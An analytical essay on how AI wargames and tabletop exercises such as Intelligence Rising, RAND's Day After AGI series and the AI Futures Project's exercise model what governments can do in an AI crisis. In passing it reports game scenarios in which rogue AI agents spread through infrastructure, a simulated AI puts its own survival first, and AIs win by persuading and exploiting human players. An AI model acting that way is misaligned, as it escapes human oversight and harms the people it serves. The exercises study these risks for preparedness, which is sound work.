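# How AI Wargames and Tabletop Exercises Represent What Governments Can Do

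## What AI exercises are and where government capacity enters them

AI wargames and tabletop exercises are role-play sessions in which people play governments, AI companies and sometimes AI systems, and act out their responses as the technology advances. Universities, think tanks and governments run them to teach officials about AI risk, explore possible futures and find gaps in preparation. Armed forces have long used wargames to train officers, and analysts were already using them to simulate nuclear catastrophe in the 1960s. Any AI exercise that includes a government has to represent government capacity, meaning what that government is able to do about AI. Designers set part of this in written rules and leave the rest to the participants.

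A move from Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, gives an idea of how much there is to settle. The team playing the United States orders nationalisation, so that private AI development passes into the hands of the state. As Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the facilitator (the person who runs the session) can then add a check for opposition in Congress or for a legal challenge by the company. Facilitators of the same game have ruled differently on this. Before anyone at the table can say what happens next, somebody has to decide:

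- whether the player speaks for the president alone, or for Congress and the courts as well;
- whether the government has the money and the staff to run what it takes over;
- whether any law allows the order;
- whether the government knows what the company has built and where the models are;
- how many months the takeover lasts, and how far AI moves on in the meantime;
- whether the company's engineers comply, resign or sue, and with what odds.

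If nobody raises one of these points, the game still rests on an assumption about it. For example, if the facilitator never mentions the courts, play proceeds as if the courts did not matter.

### Terms

The EA Forum entry *Tabletop exercises* defines a tabletop exercise in emergency planning as an informal meeting in which members of an emergency team talk through their roles and responses. In the AI version, people play decision-makers and talk or act their way through a scenario in a facilitated session lasting a few hours. In a wargame, players' decisions change the situation that they and other players then face. Many AI exercises are called by either name.

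In the *Futures* version of their paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) sort games by size. A decision game takes an hour or two and consists of a prompt followed by questions about what participants would do and why. Tabletop exercises take longer to prepare and play. A full-scale wargame lasts days, sometimes more than a week, and may take a year or more to plan. Longer games yield more detailed information but cost much more, which helps to explain why most of what people have learned from AI exercises comes from sessions of an afternoon or less.

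A turn is one round of decisions and represents a period of time in the scenario. Adjudication means deciding the result of a player's action. In the simplest games, the facilitator decides. Other organisers roll dice, apply written rules, compare the resources each side has committed, or hear arguments for and against success. If they want more objectivity or expect players to distrust the facilitator, they appoint a white cell, which is one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate. Decision games often have no adjudication because the decisions are used for discussion and don't affect the scenario. In that format, a government player can recommend anything without anyone ruling on whether it would have worked.

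The after-action report is the organisers' written account of what players did and said, and of what the organisers conclude from it. At RAND, the American policy research institute, notetakers record the discussion, and analysts who watched it compare the notes from several runs to identify the issues that shaped decisions and the capabilities and plans that players wanted. The Intelligence Rising paper draws instead on the recollections of the game's three senior facilitators, covering 43 games, which an elicitation specialist collected in a structured way. Both accounts reflect what the organisers noticed and thought worth recording.

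### Four exercises

Intelligence Rising grew out of an unstructured role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. It usually has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies, and a game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. Each team commits to its moves without seeing the others', and the facilitator resolves all the moves together, using scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power.

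Each exercise in RAND's Day After AGI series represents a single government. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition; one common version is AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human.) Ten to 16 participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them through two turns in two hours. The first published report in the series was *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, October 2025). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) followed with a biological scenario. RAND reports on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page that it has run hundreds of simulations.

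The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which AI advances at the pace of that forecast. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the AI researcher Steven Adler, describes one session in which a dozen people took roles that included US president and chief of staff. They played half-hour rounds that each represented a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The event page *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later version that starts in January 2028 and moves month by month.

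On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives worked through five scenarios for AI in 2030, from a stall in progress to a superintelligence outside human control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's summary, *AI National Security Scenarios*, is closer to a record of discussion than to a game report, but it is included here because its recommendations concern what governments should prepare to do.

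### What an exercise is for

The designer Elizabeth Bartels's 2020 dissertation, as summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, distinguishes four types of game that can inform policy. System exploration games draw out how experts understand a problem and how they think it may develop. In alternative conditions games, organisers vary the circumstances and compare what players decide. Innovation games are used to find options that break with current practice, and evaluation games to judge players' actions against a standard. All four involve collecting data. Teaching is a separate purpose, for which the result that matters is what players learn.

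Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, though its designers also use it to explore. RAND's exercises both explore and search for options, since each report lists the issues players struggled with and the capabilities and plans they wished they had. The Ottawa workshop was exploratory; its organisers asked participants to set likelihood aside and consider what would follow if a scenario came about. An alternative conditions game would be the most useful type for studying government capacity. One could run the same crisis twice, first with a government that can seize a data centre and then with one that cannot, and compare the results. None of the four exercises varies the government's powers in this way, at least as their organisers describe them.

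None of the organisers offers a forecast. RAND's goal is "not prediction but preparedness", as Girven writes in the newsletter of its AGI centre. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, says they can show how and why an outcome came about but cannot predict what will happen. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks, Bartels tells sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis and focused ones more specific hypotheses, and she does not list probabilities among the results. Still, a sentence such as "the government acted too late in most games" reads like a forecast to people who were not at the exercise. Such misreading is familiar enough in the military field that *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) is entirely about the misuse of games. It builds on an essay by a professor named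 Rubel that sorted such misuses into five types.

Design choices that suit an exercise's purpose can make it less accurate as a forecast. In Intelligence Rising, the designers deliberately speed up AI progress. This makes sense for a four-hour teaching session, since players who never reach advanced AI learn little about it. But if a treaty takes as many turns to negotiate as it would in a slower game, AI advances further in the meantime, and governments look slow partly because of the game's design. Shortcuts can have the opposite effect. If the facilitator lets a presidential order take effect at once so the group can finish on time, the state looks faster and more obedient than any real one.

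In exploratory exercises, the choice of crisis can affect how capable a government appears. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through digital systems worldwide. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many participants called current capabilities insufficient because the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. This finding can help planners identify missing capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence of how weak the US government is, because the designers chose how far the agents had spread before the players first heard of them.

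### The six design settings

The questions about the nationalisation order come down to six design settings, meaning choices by the designers that fix what government players have.

| Setting | What it fixes | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roles | Who speaks for the government, and which parts of it have no player | RAND's players advise a president whom nobody plays |
| Resources | What the government owns and can spend | Intelligence Rising scores its budget and three kinds of power |
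| Powers | What the government may order, and whom it may order | Nationalisation, with or without Congress |
| Information | What the government knows, and when it learns it | RAND's players hear only in the second turn who carried out the attack |
| Time | How much scenario time a turn covers, and how long an order takes | Half an hour of the AI Futures Project's exercise stands for a few months |
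| Chance that an order works | The odds of success, and who sets them | The facilitator's check for a legal challenge |

The settings interact, and a limit in one can be mistaken for a limit in another. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted to take vulnerable infrastructure offline before the agents reached it, but they did not know which infrastructure was vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. A government in that position may have every legal power it needs and still be unable to give a useful order. Someone who read only that the shutdown did not happen might conclude that the president needs new emergency powers, when what the participants lacked was information.

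Designers also set some conditions by leaving them unspecified. RAND tells its players that the realities of the current year persist unless the scenario changes them. This is a sensible default for a crisis 12 to 18 months away, and it removes the need for a rulebook. It also means that much of the government's capacity in the exercise depends on what participants believe. When participants described the government's ability to shut down infected systems as poor, they were reporting a belief about the real United States, not a rule of the exercise. Such a belief may be well founded, particularly if the participant has held the relevant job, but it is expert opinion that the exercise did not test.

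### Ability and willingness

Capacity is what a government is able to do, as distinct from what it is willing to do. A report that a government "failed to act" may not show which was lacking. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, participants sought to shut down potentially infected systems but noted that the government had poor means of doing so, because private companies, some of them foreign, build and run the machines. By contrast, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law, lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders, and presidents have used it repeatedly. If a player acting as president leaves it unused, that reflects the player's politics or caution, not the reach of the law.

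Whether a limit reflects ability or willingness depends on whom one counts as the government. If Congress blocks a nationalisation order, the player acting as president is unable to nationalise, but the American state as a whole is unwilling, because Congress could have said yes. The workable solution is to judge capacity from the player's role, which makes the choice of roles more important than it first appears. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race between AI developers is very sensitive to who holds power in the United States. Much of that sensitivity surely comes from willingness, but a new administration can also dismiss the staff or close the office needed to carry out an order.

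An exercise overstates capacity if its government can do more, sooner or more reliably than a real one could in the same situation, and understates it in the reverse case. Nobody can observe a real government in that situation, because AGI remains hypothetical and there are no past AGI crises to consult. Powers that officials seldom use are hard to gauge, since nobody knows how courts and companies will respond until the first serious use. Some of what governments can do is secret. Capacity also changes over time. A scenario that starts next year can include today's agencies, but if it runs for several years, its designers have to guess at new laws and institutions or assume that none will appear.

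A reader can therefore judge whether each setting in an exercise overstates or understates government capacity, but only roughly by how much. If a nationalisation order takes effect within the turn, with no check for opposition from Congress or the courts, the exercise overstates the order's chance of working, because the real chance is less than 100%. The same exercise may understate the government's resources by allowing it two moves a turn, when a real administration pursues dozens of policies at once. These errors need not cancel out, so judging the whole exercise requires weighing which of them did more to produce the ending.

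## Choosing who plays the government

Designers have to decide who will speak for the government before they write rules about money or legal powers. Most AI exercises use a single player acting as president, a president with one or two colleagues, or a council of department and agency heads. A part of the government that no one plays can act only if someone at the table remembers it.

### One president, a small team or a council

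The designers of Intelligence Rising tried both smaller casts in the game's early years. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a session in Cambridge in which three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The facilitator alone decided how technology advanced and what the players' actions led to. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income that kept most people content, and a Chinese plan to settle 10,000 citizens on Mars that year.

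The third player speaks for the whole EU, but no such office exists. The EU has a president of the Commission, which proposes laws, and a president of the European Council, where the heads of the member governments meet. Neither can commit the 27 member countries to a course of action on their own authority. A player who can do so has far more capacity than the real Union. A player who speaks for the whole US government also has more capacity than the real government, but by a smaller margin.

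The designers then built a version for eight players, with two in each government and two in each company. The American team was the president and the secretary of defense. This gives the president someone to argue with, but it also makes the team more likely to choose military answers, since nobody represents the Justice Department or the Commerce Department, which runs export controls on AI chips. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Babcock and others in which people interpreted the same briefing differently according to their assigned role, so the choice of second role affects which options a government team notices.

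RAND's Principals Committee is the largest government cast, with 10 to 16 players. They discuss courses of action proposed by their fictional staff, then recommend a way ahead to the president. The exercise ends there, so it can't show a president rejecting the advice or taking a month to act on it.

| Cast | Example | What one player can settle alone | Who has no seat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
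| One president | The three-president game in Cambridge | Everything the government does | Cabinet, Congress, courts, regulators, states |
| President and one colleague | The eight-player version of Intelligence Rising | Nearly everything, after a short talk | Most of the cabinet, Congress, courts, regulators, states |
| Council of agency heads | RAND's Day After AGI exercises | Nothing; the group recommends | President, Congress, courts, states, allies |

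Leaving a role out of a game can make the government look either stronger or weaker than it is. Leaving out Congress removes a check on the president, but it also means no one can pass a new law or vote extra money. Judges can suspend an order within days, so a game without courts usually overstates what the president can do. Regulators' staff have much of the government's practical knowledge, such as how to inspect a company, so a game without them may understate what the government can do. States and allies can obstruct a policy, but they also have police, laws and chip factories that the federal government lacks.

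Small casts also agree faster, for reasons that have little to do with the crisis. Two people form only one pair that could disagree, while ten form 45 and 16 form 120. In a two-hour exercise, 16 participants have at most seven and a half minutes each to speak on average, whereas a president and a chief of staff can talk through most of a half-hour round. If a plan needs the consent of several officials, and each would independently agree 90% of the time, two officials will both agree 81% of the time, but ten will all agree only 35% of the time. The real gap is smaller because a president can overrule a reluctant department. However, a department that loses an argument can still delay the plan, and a two-person cast has nobody to play that department.

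A small cast brings less knowledge to the game. Avin and colleagues take from the policy scholar Edward Parson the view that role-play suits problems whose options are poorly known and which require large, complex organisations to work together. Two players can't supply much of the knowledge held in those organisations. If neither has heard of a statute or an agency, the government in the game can't use it. RAND makes up for some of this with courses of action written by its staff, but this means the designers choose the options. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, players have to think of the options themselves. When a reader of *AI 2027* proposed several strategies missing from the scenario, someone who had helped run the group's games replied that the ideas were plausible but had never come up in play, which might be due to the players' lack of imagination.

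Designers can also use a large group of players. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes a preview of D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame*, in which about 40 players took on roles in AI companies, venture capital and the Chinese government over three rounds. Such a game represents more of society, but one game master still has to resolve everyone's actions, and the post's author found the result too lightweight.

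### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercises place a small government among other powerful actors. According to the project's *About Us* page, sessions last four hours with 8 to 14 people, and there have been more than 30. Earlier sessions, with hundreds of different players, informed the writing of *AI 2027*.

Play begins in April 2027 of that scenario. An American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers. China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and is running its own copy. The organisers start here because they regard it as the last point in their scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. They think major government intervention is unlikely before an AI can do the work of a research engineer, and that governments will consider extreme moves afterwards. The forecast is defensible, but starting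 here assumes that the government had no licensing law or security rule that might have prevented the theft, and the government player has no chance to introduce one beforehand.

The later version that the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised has one role each for the US government, China, and the press and public. Other players take the leading company's leadership, its safety team, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and represents one to three months, so a session of three to four hours covers six months to two years if play fills all of it.

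The number of people who play the US government varies. In the Montréal version it is a single role. The session that Adler joined had both a president and a chief of staff, while one person played the entire AI safety community. In either case the president can decide after consulting at most one colleague. Congress, the courts and the Pentagon are part of the rest of the world, so they resist only when the facilitator has the time and inclination to make them.

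The president in this exercise is also unusually well informed. The Montréal organisers recommend *AI 2027* as background reading, so the person playing the president may arrive knowing that AI progress is about to accelerate and that the systems may not share human values. A real president would hear this from advisers who disagree, while dealing with other business. The instructions ask players to act as their character would, given what the character knows, but that is hard for players who already know the game's premise.

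Most sessions end with superintelligence, according to the AI Futures Project. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. Many games end with one person taking over the world, according to the notes for The Win-Win Podcast's *#39* (2025), an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo.

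That last result is somewhat suspect because the casting makes it easier to reach. When one player represents the whole US government or a company's whole leadership, nobody inside the organisation can refuse an order, leak it or resign over it. A real president who tried to seize power would need thousands of people to go along. The organisers may be right that advanced AI would remove this obstacle by replacing those people, but a game that leaves them out can't show how much of an obstacle they would be.

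The AI player also affects how strong the government looks. Adler's dice gave him an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival before the good of humanity. He points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's, which makes the humans' job easier than the premise implies. Other sessions may have made the humans' job too hard. One participant reported that AIs could take over by persuasion early on, before they were superhuman at it, by exploiting conflicts between humans, and was unsure that real AIs would be as persuasive. Persuasion is easier when the AI has to win over only the one or two people playing the government. In Washington, it would also have to get past rival agencies and members of Congress who want the opposite.

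One player who had tried both the AI Futures exercise and *The Endgame* wanted a more faithful response to creative strategies than a game master can give in quick, improvised rulings. The player said the AI Futures session took more than six hours and *The Endgame* an hour and a half, and thought the shorter game had taught about as much.

### Giving the president will and competence

In some variants of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the designers decide in advance what kind of people run a government. One participant described two of these variants. In the first, which used a scenario similar to one called Plan A, the US executive was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participant expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, the pause succeeded, and the humans won easily. In the second, called Optimal China,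 the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it regarded both human extinction and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. The other players, including the companies and Europe, behaved roughly as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

Plan A does not test whether an American president could bring about a pause, because the designers assumed the will and the skill and the players worked out what followed. The game is still useful for exploring whether the other powers would go along if Washington wanted a pause and pursued it well. In this session they did, which the participant attributes to bargaining power. If the talks fail, the United States can fall back on winning the race and accepting some risk of an AI takeover, so China gains from almost any deal that leaves it a share of the future. China has less computing power and less influence abroad. It had nothing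 to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about takeover risk, and in the game it couldn't persuade even Brazil to back its counterproposal.

Together, the variants come close to an alternative conditions game, since they move the same will and competence from one government to the other and allow a comparison of the endings. The comparison is weak because it rests on one session of each variant, the AI player drew the AI's goals from a distribution that included both aligned and misaligned ones, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. He also conceded that China's position was rough, and the scenario left China only about nine months before superintelligence. The AIs might have won because of their goals or China's caution, rather than because China lacks leverage.

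The variants also change two things at once: how worried the government is and how competent it is. A worried but clumsy government might announce a pause and fail to enforce it, while a competent but unworried one might run a very efficient race. Four sessions, one for each combination of worry and competence, would begin to separate the two effects. Competence is harder to represent because designers have to define it. It could mean that orders take effect sooner, that officials receive accurate reports, or that the president gets better advice. If a designer simply gives the role to a clever player, the government makes wiser decisions but is no better at carrying them out.

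People who give up an afternoon to play a game about AI will usually pay closer attention to AI than a president can. So unless the designers instruct the player to be distracted, sceptical or badly briefed, an ordinary session rests on the unstated assumption that the White House is fairly competent and interested.

### Federal players and absent governors

In RAND's Societal Warfare games, the government faces a crisis that begins at home. China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI-related job losses and safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran the game seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, using its usual Principals Committee format.

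RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) reports that players struggled to work out who was behind the events in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart. It also identifies critical gaps in coordination between the federal government and the states. State and local officials may face such a campaign first and have to respond without clear federal communication or enough understanding of the systems involved. The report's recommendations include naming clear leads for campaigns that cross jurisdictions.

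Nobody in these games played a governor, a mayor or a state police chief. Games with only federal players can show that people in federal roles don't know whom to call, disagree about who should lead, or forget the states until late in the discussion. That is enough evidence to justify writing a contact list, but it covers only the federal side. The claim about what state officials would lack comes from what the players and analysts believe about the states. Nobody in a state role was there to confirm it, or to say that the state had already closed the highway and called out its own cyber team.

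Exercises with state players reveal things that an all-federal cast would have to guess. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, ran two scenarios, neither about AGI, in which governors had roles alongside a president. The Texas governor was a Republican and the California governor a Democrat, to match the parties then in office, and the president was a Democrat seeking re-election. Disputes between the state and federal governments escalated and often led to prolonged litigation, which CNAS concludes delays an effective response. RAND's players had described a shortage of communication, but these governors could be in full communication with Washington and still oppose it, so a contact list would not resolve their disputes.

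CNA (2026), a nonprofit research organisation that works for the US military, reports on a pilot game for the National Guard, the reserve force that governors command unless the president calls it into federal service. States strongly preferred to keep certain specialised teams local, including anything related to cyber response. In an AI crisis, a federal player might well assume that those teams were available. The pilot also showed that a Guard member in a rural area may be the town's police or fire chief, so mobilising the Guard takes away the local emergency service. There were likely to be too few liaison officers.

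CNA recommended adding still more local, state and federal agencies to the game. The National Guard Bureau also plans to involve every state and territory by sending their Guard headquarters 54 copies of CNA's *Presidio Endeavor* (2026), a wargame about the home front during a long war. The Bureau's wargaming branch will run sessions with several states to train headquarters staff to run the game themselves and to gather data. An AI exercise could borrow the idea more cheaply by having three people in a second room play a governor's office. They would receive only what the federal players chose to send them, which would test the coordination gap that RAND's players could only describe.

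Allies raise the same difficulty. RAND's report calls allied coordination essential but underdeveloped, again based on the views of players who all represented one country. When the AI Futures exercise includes a player for Europe, the American players have to ask another person for Europe's cooperation. But that player represents dozens of governments, and one person can reach a decision more easily than those governments can agree.

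### Who has played

The choice of players matters in much the same way as the choice of roles. Of the 43 games that Intelligence Rising's facilitators reviewed, played between September 2020 and July 2024, five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. Players there are likely to be more worried about AI than officials are, and readier to spend a government's effort on safety. This most directly affects how willing the government in the game is to act. It can also make the government look weaker than it is, if players who have read a great deal about AI know little about the daily work of a commerce department.

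Players also bring their politics with them. In Intelligence Rising, an election can change the president in the middle of a game, and Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues report that players struggle to switch between presidents of different parties. A team that spent two turns building an agency for a Democratic president tends to go on protecting it for a Republican one. A game of this kind is likely to overstate the continuity of American policy and leave out what a new administration might abolish.

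The AI Futures Project lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists among its past players, but mentions no one from the executive branch. If the researchers play the companies and a journalist plays the White House, the company players will draw on experience while the government player relies on news coverage, which could help the companies come out ahead. RAND's Societal Warfare players included former federal officials as well as law students, academics and RAND's own researchers. Former officials know which powers the government could use in practice when they left.

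Some organisers outside AI recruit players more deliberately. The forum post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* quotes Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, on five exercises about an authoritarian candidate winning the US presidency. The 175 participants included Republicans, Democrats and independents, as well as veterans of the first Trump administration and of earlier administrations of both parties. With a pool like that, organisers could represent a change of president by replacing the people who play the government.

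A narrow pool of players is less of a problem when it matches the question. *AGI animals wargame*, set in January 2029 under a Vance administration, was designed to test whether animal advocates' strategies would still work as AI advanced, so it needed animal advocates as players. The game provides little evidence about what the Vance administration could do.

### Whether role-play predicts decisions

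Designers sometimes answer such worries by pointing to evidence that role-play forecasts real decisions, even when amateurs play the roles. Avin and colleagues make this argument, citing work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong. Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (International Journal of Forecasting, 2011) reports one of the main experiments. The researchers asked people to predict the decisions that the parties had made in nine real conflicts, and told them to think through how each party would see the situation.

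The 27 postgraduate students from a naval school, whom the researchers counted as experts, made 101 forecasts and got 31% right. The 103 second-year university students made 107 forecasts and got 33% right. Both results were only slightly better than the 28% expected from guessing. But when groups of novices took the roles of the parties and interacted with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. Avin and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of working out alone how several people with conflicting goals will respond to one another, which a group acting out the conflict doesn't have to do.

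This is a good reason to prefer a role-play to an expert's unaided opinion about what rivals will do, but it falls well short of showing that AI exercises predict what governments will do. Nine conflicts is a small sample, however many groups play each one, and predictions that are right 60% of the time are still often wrong. The guessing rate implies that forecasters chose among three or four possible decisions on average, whereas a president in an AI game has no fixed list of options. The researchers also wrote their descriptions after the events, when it was clear which facts had mattered, while the designer of an AI exercise has to decide which facts matter beforehand. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who advocate the method.

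Intelligence Rising also differed from the experiments in its early instructions, in which Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic but not too conservative. They wanted about one action in ten to be one that the player gave a 10% chance of being taken. This is a sensible way to explore unusual futures, but it means that the decisions in those games were never meant to be the players' best guesses.

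Survey experiments provide the nearest large body of evidence on whether officials would play differently from other people. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given both to political elites and to the general public. He found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions, and that many of the groups' differences in attitude come from characteristics such as age or education rather than from expertise. These findings are somewhat reassuring for an organiser who has to fill the cabinet with students. However, survey respondents react to a written situation in a few minutes and don't have to bargain, invent a policy or find an agency to carry it out.

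Green and Armstrong's experiments and Kertzer's comparison both examined which option people choose from those presented to them. A law student may choose much as a former deputy secretary would, but the former deputy secretary is more likely to know that an unlisted option exists, that the office responsible for it has six staff, and that the last attempt ended in court. Neither line of research tested that kind of knowledge, and an exercise about government capacity depends on it more than on the choices.

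## Giving the government resources and a limited number of actions

After choosing who plays the president, a designer has to decide what resources the president can use and how much the president can do each turn. Intelligence Rising is a good example because its designers have published an outline of the rules and an account of how they changed them.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Each turn, every team chooses policy actions, which players describe in their own words, and separately assigns its AI researchers, or "talent", to projects. The players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, allow two policy actions per round, at least one of them public, and require each team to assign all its talent. The slides don't distinguish between states and companies, so the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet all have the same limit.

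The four scores pay for different things:

| Score | What teams use it for |
| --- | --- |
| Hard power | Military action against other actors |
| Soft power | Shaping public narratives, attracting talent, influencing world events, developing legislation |
| Cyber power | Hacking other actors, or defending against them |
| Budget | Strengthening the other scores, hiring talent, buying a position on the world stage |

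The scores let a facilitator compare very different actors, but they represent some parts of government oddly. Legislation comes under soft power, so a president uses the same score to pass a law as to win over foreign opinion. The budget is a single number that a team can spend as it likes on stronger armed forces or more researchers, whereas Congress approves money for particular purposes. Companies and states also share one scale, and in one online game the facilitator considered Alphabet's cyber power greater than that of the United States.

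Teams use talent to advance along a technology tree, a chart of which technologies come before others. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial and error) in increasingly complex settings. At the fourth and highest level, teams can build either AGI, which in this game means a single agent pursuing goals, or Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised systems.

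A government's scores rise when it develops new technologies. In the slides' example, a general language model gives its developer a unit of talent, a text-completion product gives a point of budget, and automated propaganda gives a point of soft power. The slides show no equivalent reward for training inspectors or writing a good law, although a facilitator could grant one. Avin and colleagues saw players in almost all games pursue more and more advanced technology as far as their resources allowed, even after earlier advances had proved destabilising. The scoring probably encourages this.

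In 2019, when a few laboratories such as DeepMind were attracting most of the best researchers, the designers made talent the scarce input to research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that computing power has since become a dominant factor. This matters for government capacity because a state can stop chips at its border or refuse a data centre a power connection, but has less control over where researchers work. A team in the game that restricts chip exports has to use a policy action and rely on the facilitator to make the restriction slow research.

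Dice determine whether research succeeds. In the first structured version, a team rolled one six-sided die for each unit of talent on a project, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success according to the player slides. If one success completes a project, a government that puts four units of talent into one project has an 80% chance of completing it. If it splits them evenly between two projects, each has a 56% chance, and the chance of completing both is 31%. This is a reasonable picture of a research programme, and it makes government players choose between pursuing more projects and having a better chance of completing one. There is no comparable mechanism for the rest of the government's work, where the number of actions is the same however many people the state employs.

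Each turn represents two years, so a US presidential election falls every second turn and a president gets four policy actions in a full term. The same players continue after an election, and the slides mention no change to the scores, so a new administration starts with everything its predecessor built. A real transition replaces thousands of political appointees and can leave posts empty for months. A congressional election would also fall in every turn, but Congress has no team that could gain or lose from it.

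### From free-form play to the policy tree

The game began without most of these rules. The 2017 role-play that inspired it had three players and "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. For the next two years, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they could think of in the time available. The government roles they tried included the executive, the military, diplomats, health officials and state research bodies. A health minister could launch a programme while the president was doing something else, but only if someone had chosen to play the health minister.

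The facilitator decided what each of these officials could achieve. The designers kept up with research on AI and AI strategy to improve their judgement. That helps a facilitator estimate when a new capability might arrive, but it is less useful for estimating how long a health ministry takes to buy software. In free-form play, a government's capacity could change between sessions just because a different person was running the game.

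In September 2019, a five-day workshop in Oxford produced the first tabletop version, which added the scores and the technology tree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the limit of two policy actions "introduced an attention economy", meaning players had to choose which problems deserved a move. Government players could now attempt much less, but they could see what resources they had and use their scores to argue with the facilitator. CSER reports that such rules made sessions more consistent, reduced the expertise needed to run them and let a wider range of people take part fully.

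This version also had a measure called "world chaos" for the harm AI did to global stability. It partly represented the danger that excitement about AI would distract states from problems such as inequality and climate change. This is a neat way to include the rest of a government's work, because neglecting it has consequences even though nobody has to use an action on climate policy.

The online version, which the designers began testing in April 2020, added ways to win and lose. A team wins if one of its scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if someone builds either one without enough safety work. These rules give government players a reason to accumulate points for their own sake, which real governments don't have. This incentive affects what a government is willing to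 do more than what it is able to do, but a reader of the results may find it hard to separate the two.

The same version introduced "concerns", a predefined set of harms from AI applications that players can try to reduce. A government player no longer has to come up with the harms alone, but still has only two actions a turn to deal with them.

In 2023 the designers added a policy tree that reflects academic work on how to govern frontier AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with the policy tree out of their review of 43 games, so their findings concern governments whose players had to come up with policies themselves. A ready-made set of policies should help players who know little about regulation and make their government look better informed. But players may stop looking for options that the designers left out, as can happen with the courses of action in RAND's exercises.

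Free-form play is still used alongside rule-based play. CSER lists five versions for different audiences, including a free-form role-play for training AI researchers and high-level decision-makers. This format makes sense for senior officials, who bring their own knowledge of what a government can do. But the people best able to judge whether two actions a turn is realistic may therefore never play under that limit.

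### One American turn

The facilitator and players of one online game later published their recollections, which let readers follow a government's turn from start to finish. Two people played the United States, and one person each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. After several turns of negotiation, all four actors had joined the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where they negotiated it. Under the agreement, the United States would police Alphabet's research, China would police Tencent's, and safety research would be public. Companies that nobody played, such as OpenAI, kept advancing.

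At the start of the turn, China was close to winning. Its player had put large resources into secret moves since the game began, and its cyber power was approaching the lead that would end the game. The Americans saw a project on the technology tree that could prevent a Chinese win if they or Alphabet completed it. Alphabet could pursue it only if the US government ignored research on autonomous cyber weapons, and the Americans agreed to do so. This major policy change used neither points nor an action, since it was only a promise not to enforce a restriction.

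The Americans also had talent to assign, and Alphabet had persuaded them to put all of it into coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. This contributed to safety but left the government with no researchers of its own working on the cyber gap. The Americans also used both of their policy actions.

Alphabet then openly assigned its researchers to human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI that the Americans had not agreed to overlook. One American player recalled having about two minutes to respond and no actions left, and realised only afterwards that they could have announced an invasion of Alphabet anyway and let the facilitator rule on it. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters in California, staking three points of hard power and seven of cyber power, partly to block an American military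 response. Alphabet was left with one unit of talent for its attempt at AGI, and the roll failed, as a single die does two times in three under the slides' rule.

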